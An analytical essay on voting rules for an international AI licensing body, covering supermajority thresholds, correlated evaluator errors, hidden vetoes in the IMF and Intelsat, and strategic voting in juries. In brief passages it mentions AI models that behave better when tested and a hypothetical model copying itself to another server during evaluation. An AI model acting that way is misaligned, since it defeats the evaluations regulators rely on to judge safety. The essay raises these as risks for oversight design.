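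The correlation between any two members' votes in this example is only 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a voting record. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) showed that large groups can still do well with correlated votes if the average correlation is low enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) found that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer if the average covariance (a measure of how far votes move together) becomes small as the group grows. When everyone reads the same report, adding members does not reduce the covariance, so a body of 150 would have the same 2% floor as a body of fifteen.

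Copying can also make a unanimous vote less reassuring than a split one. In the example, a ten-to-five vote divides the odds of danger by 1,024, but a fifteen-to-nothing vote divides them by less than six. Fifteen fallible people who judged separately would rarely all agree, so a unanimous vote probably reflects copying. Real copying is usually partial, and some cases are so easy that everyone should agree, so a charter shouldn't treat unanimity as a reason to refuse a licence. It could reasonably have staff check whether members had separate grounds for their votes before a unanimous licence takes effect.

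For AI, one time in ten may be optimistic. Members will mostly be reading the applicant's own account of its model, and a model that behaves better when it is being tested could fool every evaluator who uses similar tests. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also warn that developers increasingly use AI to help write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. The result can look coherent without anybody properly understanding it, especially under time pressure.

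Barrett and colleagues propose that each decision-maker write a statement showing that they can explain the safety case, challenge it and predict what follows from it. The statement would also list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this understanding but did not try them on anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would work. The idea still suits a licensing body, because a member who cannot explain the case for a run is in effect copying someone else's vote.

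### How many separate evaluations

The n in the formula should therefore be the number of separate judgements, not the number of members. Suppose the body commissions three evaluation teams, each as reliable as a member in the example, and five members follow each team. Reaching ten votes then takes the support of two of the three teams, and the body approves 10% of dangerous runs. Even if all three teams favour a run, approval is justified only if L/B is below 576.

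At a ratio of 1,000, the body would need at least four such teams, all voting in favour, and would then approve only 41% of safe runs. With nine teams and a threshold of seven, it would approve 74%. But nine full evaluations of every frontier model would be expensive, and there are probably not nine teams able to do them.

Better teams would help more than extra ones. If a team were right 95% of the time about both safe and dangerous runs, two favourable reports would be enough at a ratio of 1,000, and 90% of safe runs would pass. This holds only if the two teams' errors are independent, so they should use different methods, run their own tests on the model and not depend on the developer for their next contract. A body with a limited budget should probably pay for two or three such teams before adding members.

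### If nobody can state the numbers

The main objection is that nobody knows L or q for catastrophic AI. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate either, and well-informed people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand or more. A formula that needs these numbers may seem useless, or worse, a way to make guesswork look scientific.

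The threshold is much less sensitive to L and q than the objection suggests. With the same fifteen members, a tenfold error in L moves the threshold by 0.83 votes, which is at most one vote after rounding. A tenfold change in q has nearly the same effect as long as q is small.

| Chance of danger | L/B = 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
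| 1 in 100 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

People at opposite corners of this table have very different views about AI, but their thresholds differ by only six votes, and most of the values lie between nine and eleven. Two people who agree on q but disagree about L by a factor of a thousand would want thresholds two or three votes apart, a difference they could negotiate over.

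A difference of two votes can still matter a great deal. If the true ratio is one million and the body uses ten votes instead of twelve, the average loss per application is 11.4 times B, compared with 0.9 times B if it refused everything. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the body uses twelve, the average loss is 0.3 times B instead of 0.07. Setting the threshold too high does less harm here than setting it too low, so uncertainty about L is a reason to add a vote or two. For the same reason, drafters who can't choose between two values of L should use their average rather than a value midway between them in the table. If 1,000 and one million seem equally likely, the average is about 500,000, and the formula gives twelve votes.

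Some people hold views that no threshold can accommodate. Once L is about ten billion times B, as it might be for someone who counts the loss of all future generations, even fifteen yes votes are not enough. That is an argument for a ban, and its supporters should make it openly instead of asking for a licensing body with an impossible voting rule. By contrast, someone who puts the chance of danger at one in a million would want only six yes votes if L were 1,000 times B.

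The objection is stronger when applied to s and d. Suppose members are only slightly better than chance, approving 60% of safe runs and 40% of dangerous ones. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold rises from ten votes to fourteen, and the body approves about 0.5% of safe runs. At a ratio of one million, it should refuse every run. Each factor of ten in L now raises the threshold by nearly three votes, so people who disagree about L will again disagree about the threshold. Bad guesses about the size of the danger have little effect on the threshold only if members can tell dangerous runs from safe ones.

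The body could partly measure its members' accuracy, which it cannot do for L. It could give members and evaluators test cases with known answers, such as models into which its staff had secretly built a dangerous ability, and count how often they noticed. The results would be better evidence than reputation, though they would not show how well members and evaluators would spot a kind of danger that nobody had foreseen.

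Every threshold implies a view about L and q, even if the legislature refuses to state one. If the members are as good as those in the example, a legislature that chooses ten votes and thinks one run in ten is dangerous is treating a false approval as roughly 600 to 9,000 times as bad as a false refusal. Legislators can argue about whether that is reasonable more easily than they can come up with a number from scratch.

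### When members want different things

A no vote can reflect a member's own interests as well as a concern about danger. Members who agree on the facts may still disagree about the decision, because a run that benefits the host state could harm its neighbours' companies or security. A second purpose of a high threshold is therefore to protect the members who lose the vote.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard analysis in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They plotted two costs against the number of votes a decision needs. The cost that a decision imposes on people who opposed it falls to zero at unanimity, because nobody can then be outvoted. The cost of reaching agreement rises steeply near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand something in return for its vote. The best threshold is where the sum of the two costs is lowest, which would be unanimity if reaching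 agreement cost nothing.

Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same trade-off to states. As Forethought summarises their argument, a stricter rule raises "decision costs" but lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. They expect states to accept lower thresholds when they are similar to each other, and when they give more weight to the future, since a state that loses today can hope to win later votes. Both conditions make a lower threshold harder to agree on for an international AI body. The United States and China are not similar in the relevant sense, and a government that thinks the next few training runs will permanently decide who leads has little interest in winning a vote ten years from now.

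Existing organisations roughly fit this prediction. According to Forethought's informal review, about 45% of the international organisations in one post-war count used majority voting and 35% used unanimity, while most of the rest weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of its weighted votes for some financial decisions and 85% to amend its founding agreement. Forethought also cites a survey in which staff of international organisations associated consensus rules with poorer problem-solving. This is only their impression, but it suggests that requiring consensus does make decisions harder.

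Conflicting interests also make votes less reliable as evidence of whether a run is safe. Suppose three of the fifteen members always support the applicant because it is based in their country, while the other twelve vote honestly. Under a ten-vote rule, approval then takes only seven of the twelve honest votes, and the share of dangerous runs approved rises from 0.01% to 0.4%. If the three instead come from rival countries and always vote no, approval takes ten of the twelve, and only 56% of safe runs pass. It works better for the three to withdraw, if the charter also lowers the threshold to eight out of twelve. About 93% of safe runs and 0.06% of dangerous ones would then pass.

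### Weitzman's rule for geoengineering

Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) derives a supermajority rule from conflicting interests alone. His example is geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. He uses an estimate of about $8 billion a year, which a single medium-sized economy could afford. Without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem, in contrast to free riding, where too few countries are willing to pay for something.

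He assumes that too much cooling does more harm than too little, for illustration three times as much per unit. Any increase should then need three-quarters of the votes, and any decrease only a quarter. Suppose that 75 people out of 100 want slightly more cooling and 25 don't. The 75 each gain one unit from an increase and the 25 each lose three, so the total gains and losses are equal. With less than 75% support, the losers lose more than the winners gain. A harm ratio of two to one gives a two-thirds threshold, and four to one gives four-fifths.

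In a body of fifteen, a two-to-one ratio means ten votes and a three-to-one ratio means twelve. These results resemble those of the first formula, but the ratios measure different things. A ratio of 1,000 in Weitzman's rule would require 99.9% of the votes, giving every member a veto. In the first formula, votes are evidence about a danger that all members want to avoid, and a few more yes votes quickly make that danger less likely. Weitzman's voters already know what suits them, so the harm to those who lose is not a mistake that more votes could correct. His ratio should therefore compare what an outvoted member suffers from a decision that is too permissive with what it suffers from one that is too strict.

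Weitzman acknowledges that the result holds only if everyone has the same harm ratio and each person's harm grows in proportion to the distance from what they want. He calls his proposal almost surely naive and admits he has no good explanation for why countries would agree to be bound by it.

For AI, the rule suits an adjustable limit, such as the largest training run that members may license, better than a yes-or-no decision on one firm. Twelve of fifteen members would have to agree to raise the limit, and any four could lower it. But firms would find it hard to plan data centres if four members could lower the limit at any time, and a lower limit would not remove models already trained under the old one. The charter could apply reductions only to runs that have not yet begun.

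Some evidence also suggests that states want a right to leave in return for accepting that they can be outvoted. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, and found that those deciding by majority or weighted votes were more likely to let members leave than those requiring unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance against future exploitation. An AI body may have to offer the same right to get states to accept a threshold of ten votes instead of fifteen, but it should require a notice period longer than a frontier training run. Otherwise a government that expected to lose a vote could leave first and approve the run itself.

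## Who gets a vote, and how vetoes return unnoticed

A threshold of ten out of fifteen removes every veto only if each member has one vote. Large states often want more than one, and unequal votes can give a member a veto even if the charter contains no explicit veto.

A member has a hidden veto if the other members' votes together fall short of the threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than one-third of the votes has a veto. With n votes in total and a threshold of k, a member has a veto once it holds n − k + 1 votes, the size of a blocking minority. In a body with fifteen votes, that means six votes at a threshold of ten but only four at a threshold of twelve. Drafters who raise the threshold to guard against false approvals can therefore create unintended vetoes.

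### Votes and power

Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. The first member has a veto, because the other two have only 50 votes between them. It needs just one of them to pass a decision, and either is enough, so the member with one vote has as much power as the member with 49. If the threshold is 67, a decision needs both large members, so each has a veto and the third member has no power.

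The Banzhaf index measures this. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to attack weighted voting in local government. For each member, the index counts how many of the combinations that can pass a decision would fail without that member. A member's index is its share of the total count for all members.

| Threshold | Combinations that pass | Times indispensable (50, 49, 1) | Banzhaf index |
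|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 + 49; 50 + 1; all three | 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 67 | 50 + 49; all three | 2, 2, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Real voting bodies can have members without power. From 1958 to 1972, the six countries of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes in its Council, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

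The index is less useful for finding vetoes. Suppose a licensing body has fifteen votes: four each for the United States and China, and one each for seven other members. At a threshold of ten, neither large state has a veto, and each has an index of 33%. At twelve, both have a veto, but each one's index falls to 24% because the small members are also harder to do without. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and so ignores alliances. A drafter should therefore do the subtraction first and use the index mainly to check that the small members have some influence.

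Abstentions can also create a veto. If the same body requires two-thirds of the votes cast and four small members abstain, a licence needs eight of the remaining eleven votes. The members other than the United States have only seven, so the United States can block the licence alone. Four votes are enough to block a licence whenever members cast fewer than twelve votes in total, so a body that ignores abstentions needs a quorum of at least twelve votes cast to prevent this.

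### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and gives larger economies more votes. In April 2017 the United States had 16.53% of the votes, Japan 6.16% and China 6.09%, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). The other members can outvote the United States on financial decisions that need 70%. But they had only 83.47% of the votes together, so the United States could block any decision that needs 85%, including amendments to the founding agreement and changes to members' quotas, which largely determine their votes.

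A threshold of 83% would have removed the American veto. The Fund originally required 80% for amendments, and its members raised this to 85% in 1978, when the American share of votes was heading below 20%. A state whose share is shrinking can thus keep its veto by getting the threshold raised.

This veto has delayed reform for years. In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to give emerging economies more representation, but in March 2014 the change still needed approval from the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains. It took effect only in January 2016, after Congress approved it. By then 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

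The next increase ran into the same problem. It would raise every quota by 50% without redistributing any votes, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Members approved it in 2023, but in April 2026 it was still waiting for approval from the US Congress, even though the treasury secretary said he supported a fund based on quotas (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). In practice, a country's legislature can therefore hold the veto, rather than its government.

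Brazil wants the next review to redistribute votes, but the countries that would lose them are reluctant to agree. The same conflict would arise in an AI body, probably sooner, because the ranking of AI powers can change faster than the ranking of economies. If a charter gives members unequal votes, it should require that their shares be recalculated by a fixed formula every few years, without members having to approve the result.

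A veto may also leave no trace in the voting record. The IMF's board rarely takes formal votes, according to Forethought, and members have little reason to put forward a proposal they know the United States will block.

### Intelsat's rule and the European veto

The satellite organisation Intelsat began in 1964 with 19 signatories, whose votes reflected their expected use of the system. The United States had 61 votes out of 100, fifteen European signatories had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0.)

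The voting rule in Article V of the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) does not mention the United States. Most decisions needed a simple majority, which the Americans had on their own. Fourteen important matters needed the extra 12.5 votes described earlier, on top of the votes of whichever member held the most. This margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days for only some of those matters.

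| Decision | Votes needed | Votes without the US | Votes without Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | just over 50 | 39 | 69.5 |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5 | 39 | 69.5 |
| Some of these after 60 days | 69.5 | 39 | 69.5 |

In Intelsat, the United States could veto any decision. Europe as a group could veto decisions on the fourteen important matters, which needed 73.5 votes, because the other members together had only 69.5. After 60 days the threshold fell to 69.5, which ended Europe's veto. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the 8.5 votes needed beyond those of the United States could all come from Canada, Australia and Japan.

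The lower margin applied only to choosing the satellite system, approving budgets, placing contracts and launching satellites. These were the urgent decisions, and they would also determine which technology the organisation used and whose companies built it. On the other ten matters, including amendments and the terms for new members, Europe's veto had no time limit.

No European country could veto a decision alone. Britain, the largest, had only 8.4 votes. This helps to explain why the Europeans wrote in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common", while the American company involved preferred to deal with them one at a time, according to documents in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. A drafter should therefore apply the test to likely alliances as well as single members.

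New members could also remove Europe's veto. They could receive up to a combined 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the other non-European members could reach the higher threshold without any European votes. The United States would keep its veto, because it would still hold 50.6% of the votes even at the 17% limit.

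The quorum rule gave the United States another veto. The members present had to hold, between them, at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member, so no meeting could take place without the United States, but one could take place without any of the Europeans. The test therefore has to cover the quorum and the rules for budgets, appointments and amendments, as well as the main vote.

The choice of what to count was also disputed. In June 1964, Soviet officials questioned why the Americans based majority control on telephone traffic and gave so little weight to television. According to Forethought, long-distance domestic calls counted too, which raised the American share further. There would be similar arguments in an AI body, because basing votes on computing power would favour the United States and basing them on population would favour India and China.

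### Double majorities, chambers and permanent seats

A double majority requires a decision to pass two counts, such as the EU's thresholds of 55% of member states and 65% of the population. A member has a veto if the others fall short on either count without it, so a drafter has to check both counts with each member removed. No EU country has 35% of the population, but the three largest together have well over that. To prevent those three from blocking everyone else, EU law requires a minority that blocks on population to include at least four countries.

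Intelsat adopted a similar solution in the permanent agreement that replaced its interim one in 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40%, still enough for a veto on Intelsat's board under a two-thirds rule. But according to Forethought, a decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, so the United States would have needed at least three allies to block one.

The fifteen-vote AI body with two large states could use the same rule with a threshold of twelve. A licence would pass with twelve votes or with the support of every member but one. Neither the United States nor China could block it alone, although they could together. This seems better than capping each state at three votes, because large states keep their extra weight in ordinary disagreements.

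Chambers give a veto to a group with a shared interest, as at the International Seabed Authority. A small chamber can also give each member a veto. If the United States and China formed a two-member chamber and each licence needed a majority there, either could block a licence alone, because one vote out of two is not a majority. If the charter instead let a chamber block a licence only by a majority against it, both would have to vote against a licence to block it.

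The UN Security Council gives its five permanent members an explicit veto. Decisions need nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block a substantive decision by voting against it. Forethought notes that small countries insisted on the high threshold so that the permanent members would always need some of their votes. As a result, any seven of the ten elected members can also block a decision.

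Members with reserved seats can block a decision together even if none of them has a veto alone. On the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Approving a budget or choosing a director takes a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes if every member votes, so any twelve of these 13 countries can block either.

### Why large states want a veto

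Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a good case that major states will demand blocking power. They consider a system in which states jointly set and update the rules that AI chips enforce. They argue that no clear mechanism could keep those rules neutral. A majority could slow a type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, either out of political hostility or to force a leading AI state to share its technology.

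They therefore expect each major state to negotiate for enough votes to block new rules alone. They give this number as n − k, but it is n − k + 1. In the earlier example with a threshold of 51, the second member has n − k = 49 votes, and the other two can still pass a rule with their 51.

The historical record mostly supports their prediction. According to Forethought, powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly because they had made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. They also accepted equal votes in GATT, the postwar trade agreement, which was mainly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave. The United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority, which issues binding licences, after failing to get weighted votes. If a body could refuse an American or Chinese training run, those states would have to give up much more control.

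A veto also has a justification beyond self-interest. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could be reasonable to require all major stakeholders' consent before development continues. But they point out that if every state must agree to a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks determines how safe the system is.

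This last point works the other way round for licences, because the members Aarne and Petrie describe vote to add a restriction, whereas members of a licensing body vote to lift one. If every major state must approve a run, the most cautious state decides whether it goes ahead.

The difference also weakens the case for a veto as self-defence. If refusal is the default, an American veto can stop a Chinese run but cannot get an American run approved, so it would be useful mainly for retaliation. To protect its own firms from unfair refusal, the United States would need the power to approve their runs by itself, which would defeat the purpose of a joint body.

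The threat of retaliation might deter other states from refusing American runs for political reasons. But two states with vetoes might agree to approve each other's runs with little scrutiny, which would be worse than deadlock if the runs were dangerous. A veto over general rules, such as a lower limit on the size of training runs, is easier to defend because it does protect a state from a hostile majority.

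Letting the other states outvote a major power could also help prevent a dangerous concentration of power, as Aarne and Petrie note. Other states most need the ability to refuse a country's next run when that country is close to an overwhelming lead in AI, and they would lose that ability if the country could veto refusals.

### Protecting a state without giving it a veto

The charter can limit what a majority may decide. For example, it could forbid the body from demanding a firm's model or trade secrets for other members' use, and require it to apply the same safety standard to every applicant. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define neutrality precisely enough to build it into a chip. This is less of a problem for a legal charter, because a court can consider a rule's purpose and effects as well as its wording.

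Such limits would protect a state's technology better than its freedom to build more. A size limit that applies to everyone still affects only the countries whose firms can exceed it. Aarne and Petrie also consider a guaranteed minimum, under which a state that rejected new rules could still use its chips for most purposes other than AI research and development. They expect major states to reject such an arrangement if it shut them out of frontier research indefinitely, and they are probably right.

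Another approach is to let other members vote on only a few questions. Forethought proposes this for an international AI project modelled on Intelsat, in which the United States would make the day-to-day decisions. This would make it easier for the United States to join, but it would be a bad deal for the other members unless they could vote on licensing large training runs.

Chambers grouped by interest protect groups better than they protect individual states. The United States and China both host leading developers, but each may want the other's firms refused, so sharing a chamber would not give either much security. Chambers would work better for countries that share a problem. Those without a frontier developer, for example, would bear some of the risk of a run but receive less of the profit.

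Uncertainty about who will be outvoted could make a majority rule acceptable without any of these protections. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a state that might become either the leader or one of the countries trying to restrain it has a reason to agree that a supermajority can stop any single member. But there is too little uncertainty now for this to work, because the leading AI powers know who they are and smaller states know they are unlikely to replace them soon.

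Temporary privileges are more promising because states are less certain about the more distant future. In a position paper of February 1964, the United States predicted that its bargaining power might be at its peak in Intelsat's early years. In return for control during those years, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. It eventually accepted the 40% cap and lost management of the system.

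An AI charter could similarly give the largest states extra votes for five years and then reduce them automatically. It should fix the reduction in advance, because a state that expects its lead to grow will be less willing to agree to one later. But five years is a long time in AI, so the most important licensing decisions might come before the extra votes expire.

### States, experts and the public

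Governments have the strongest claim to seats on an international body, because they can enforce its decisions. A host state can send inspectors to a data centre or cut off its power, and the body will usually depend on it to do so. But governments vote on their interests as well as on the evidence. Giving a state several representatives instead of several votes would not change much. As Aarne and Petrie observe, the state would have a reason to make them all vote the same way.

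Small states could share a seat, as they do at the IMF, although the smallest may then have little say. In 2017, the same IMF director cast Armenia's 2,752 votes and Belgium's 65,571. If a shared seat in an AI body carries one vote, the countries that share it will need a rule for casting it, and the test for hidden vetoes applies to that rule too.

Independent experts are better placed to judge whether a run is safe, and they may accept being outvoted more easily. Forethought, drawing on a 1980 study, reports that early international technical unions could use majority voting partly because experts were more willing than diplomats to accept it. But experts who trained together and read the same evaluations may make the same mistakes, and their knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. They would also need fixed terms and protection from dismissal,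 or the governments that appointed them could tell them how to vote.

Members of the public have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since they would suffer the consequences of a false approval and lose the benefits after a false refusal. The body could choose them by lot, as courts choose jurors, which would make it hard for governments or firms to pick sympathetic people. But they would depend heavily on whoever explained the evidence to them, and would probably be worse than experts at spotting a weak safety case.

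A mixed body can use all three, but its designers should compare each group's seats with the number of votes needed to block a decision. With five seats for each group and a threshold of ten, no group has a veto, and any two groups can approve a run if all their members vote for it. At a threshold of twelve, any four members can block a run, so each group has a veto if four of its five members vote together. If the body needs the higher threshold, it could let the experts decide whether a run is safe enough to consider and leave the final vote to the other two groups, but the experts would then have a veto as a group.

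### Why firms should not vote

Firms know more than anyone else about their own models, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals may have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Giving industry a seat has precedents. Forethought lists one seat for the vaccine industry on the board of Gavi, which helps poor countries obtain vaccines, alongside five for developing countries and five for donors. Unlike Gavi, a body licensing AI would decide whether products are safe enough to sell, and only about four to six firms would regularly apply to it.

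If six of those firms each held one of the fifteen seats, they would have a joint veto under a ten-vote rule. If they agreed to support each other's applications, approval would take only four of the other nine votes. If those nine members were as reliable as the ones in the earlier calculations, the body would then approve 8.6% of dangerous runs instead of 0.01%. If the firms instead always voted against their rivals, an applicant would need its own vote and all nine of the others, and only 13% of safe runs would pass. Excluding a firm from votes on its own applications would not solve either problem, because it would still vote on its rivals' applications.

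In Intelsat, the 61 American votes belonged to the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that the US government had set up. COMSAT also managed the satellite system, recommended contractors and then voted on the larger contracts. Its own pay was one of the fourteen matters that needed 12.5 extra votes, so COMSAT could not set its pay alone but could veto any proposal.

This arrangement was possible because the treaty let each government name a public or private body to sign and vote in its place. An AI charter should bar members from appointing a developer, its employees or its investors as their representatives. Otherwise a firm could legally get a vote through its host state.

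The body can still learn what firms know without letting them vote. It can require an applicant to answer questions and hand over its test results, and it can invite competitors to comment on technical standards. A firm that disagrees with a refusal should be able to reply to the evidence against it and appeal to a court.

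## How members should vote and what they should see

The error rates given earlier for each threshold assume that members vote on their own evidence. A strict threshold can give them a reason to disregard it. If all fifteen members must approve a run, one member's vote changes the outcome only when the other fourteen vote yes. A member with a worrying test result may reason that fourteen colleagues are unlikely to all approve a dangerous run, decide that the result was probably a false alarm, and vote yes. But if several members reason this way, the fourteen yes votes are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

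### The jury model

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out the consequences for juries. Each juror in their model privately receives one signal of guilt or innocence, which is right more often than not. The jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, they vote without talking to each other, and a single vote for acquittal is enough to acquit. In a licensing body that requires unanimity to approve a run, approval corresponds to conviction, a dangerous run to an innocent defendant, and a worrying test result to a signal of innocence.

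In the earlier example with fifteen members, one run in ten is dangerous, each member gets a reassuring result from 80% of safe runs and 20% of dangerous ones, and a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal. If fourteen members vote honestly and all say yes, the odds of danger fall to about 1 in 2.4 billion. If the last member then gets a worrying result, the odds rise to about 1 in 600 million. Blocking the run makes sense only if the odds are above 1 in 1,000, so this member should still vote yes.

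The same reasoning applies to everyone else. But if all fifteen always voted yes, their votes would contain no information, and a worried member should go back to voting no. The stable point, or equilibrium, lies in between. Members with a reassuring result vote yes, and members with a worrying one vote yes with some probability σ. The chance of a yes vote is then y₁ = s + (1 − s)σ for a safe run and y₂ = d + (1 − d)σ for a dangerous one, where s and d are now the chances of a reassuring result. A worried member has no reason to prefer either vote when:

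q/(1 − q) × (1 − d)/(1 − s) × (y₂/y₁)ⁿ⁻¹ = B/L

The left side is the odds of danger for a worried member who knows that the other n − 1 members have voted yes. With the numbers above, σ is 47%, so nearly half of the members with a worrying result vote for the run anyway. With a threshold of twelve, a similar calculation gives a σ of 16%.

| Votes needed | How members vote | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs approved |
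|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Honestly | 0.01% | 94% |
| 12 | Honestly | 0.0001% | 65% |
| 12 | Strategically | 0.02% | 76% |
| 15 | Honestly | almost 0% | 4% |
| 15 | Strategically | 0.03% | 19% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity lets through more than twice as many dangerous runs as the ten-vote rule and refuses 81% of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found more generally that unanimity can produce high rates of both errors, and that a larger jury may then convict more innocent people. Under other rules that require a fixed fraction of the votes, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the jury grows.

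A threshold of ten votes makes the best use of honest votes and also gives members no reason to vote strategically. A member's vote is decisive when nine of the other fourteen vote yes. If that member's own result is worrying, the evidence is nine reassuring results to six worrying ones. The odds of danger are then 1 in 576, which is too high, so the member should vote no. If the result is reassuring, the evidence is ten to five and the odds fall to 1 in 9,216, so the member should vote yes.

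This limits the earlier advice to add a vote or two when nobody is sure how bad a false approval would be. If the charter requires twelve votes but the members privately think ten would be enough, some of them will compensate by voting yes against their own evidence. Dangerous approvals then roughly double compared with the ten-vote rule, although the drafters expected them to fall about a hundredfold. The extra votes work as intended if the members share the drafters' caution, because honest voting is the best response to a twelve-vote rule for members who consider a false approval a million times worse than a false refusal. A charter with a high threshold should therefore state how much worse members should consider a false approval than a false refusal.

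### The laboratory test

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1997) tested whether real people vote this way, using groups of three and six. Each group had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Every subject privately drew one ball, whose colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted. Some groups decided by majority. Others needed a unanimous vote to choose one of the jars, which stood for conviction.

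Under unanimity, about 36% of subjects in groups of three and 48% in groups of six voted for the "conviction" jar when their own ball pointed to the other one. The model predicts 31% and 65%. Under majority rule, the share was below a quarter in both group sizes. Many people therefore do vote against their own evidence when a rule requires unanimity, and they probably don't need game theory to do it, since it is natural to think you drew an odd ball when everyone else seems happy.

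The published version, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), reports that groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This is partly because a small change in individual behaviour has a large effect when six votes must all agree. If 65% of those whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict, six people wrongly convict 19% of the time, but if 48% do, the rate falls to about 7%. Some subjects also voted to acquit when their ball pointed to guilt, and under unanimity one such vote is enough to prevent a conviction.

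The experiment therefore doesn't show that unanimity would license more dangerous runs than a lower threshold. It better supports the narrower claim that a unanimous yes is less informative than it appears. The stakes were also very small, and an official who might have to explain a disaster could be much less willing to vote yes despite a worrying result.

In some sessions the subjects took a straw poll, a first vote that decided nothing, and saw the totals before the real one. Most of them reported their ball honestly and then largely followed the poll. If everyone is honest in the straw poll, nobody has to guess what the others know, so nobody has a reason to vote strategically.

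### When discussion helps

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds two features of real trials to the model, limited communication and the possibility of a mistrial. With either one, honest voting can be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

Mistrials matter because the original model treats a failed vote to convict as an acquittal. Povilonis (2026) explains that in 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it is hung. A juror's vote is then decisive both when the other eleven want to convict and when they want to acquit. In the second situation, the other votes are evidence of innocence, so a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt has good reason to vote to acquit.

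A licensing body could copy this by requiring as many votes to refuse as to approve, but it would often reach no decision. After a deadlock, a court can retry the case before new jurors, but a licensing body would have to put the application back to the same fifteen people, and the default would apply in the meantime.

Discussion is more useful, but it depends on members wanting the same thing. Suppose members report their results before voting, and most of them think ten reassuring results out of fifteen are enough. One more cautious member wants twelve. If nine others report reassuring results and this member truthfully reports a tenth, the run will go ahead against the member's wishes. The member can stop it by reporting a worrying result instead. A member from the host state who would be satisfied with nine has the opposite incentive, and may describe a worrying result as reassuring to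 bring the count up to ten.

Neither member loses anything by lying, because in every other case what they report doesn't change the outcome. Once the other members realise this, they will discount what both say.

Members can be honest with each other without having identical views. In the example, anyone who thinks a false approval is between 576 and 9,216 times as bad as a false refusal would want to require the same ten votes. Twelve safety engineers might all fall within that range. Representatives of the United States, China and several countries without a frontier developer probably would not, and some would also care about who gains from the run. Members of such a body could start bargaining in the straw poll instead of reporting what they believe.

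The voting rule won't necessarily make members talk more either. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Because discussion takes time, members may also stop once they have enough votes, even if someone still has a relevant result to report. The chair should therefore hear from every member before any vote, including those whose support seems unnecessary.

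The best protection against selective reporting is to make members discuss evidence that others can check. A member who says "I am not convinced" gives the others nothing to check, but if a member claims that the model copied itself to another server in the fourth test, every member should be able to look in the logs. A member can still leave out an inconvenient result, so the evaluators should send their complete results to all fifteen members.

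### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on matters such as new medicines, and they often vote in public. Members used to vote one after another. Wood, a former FDA official, said each member commented and voted in the context of the earlier votes. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends simultaneous voting instead, by a show of hands, cards or written ballots.

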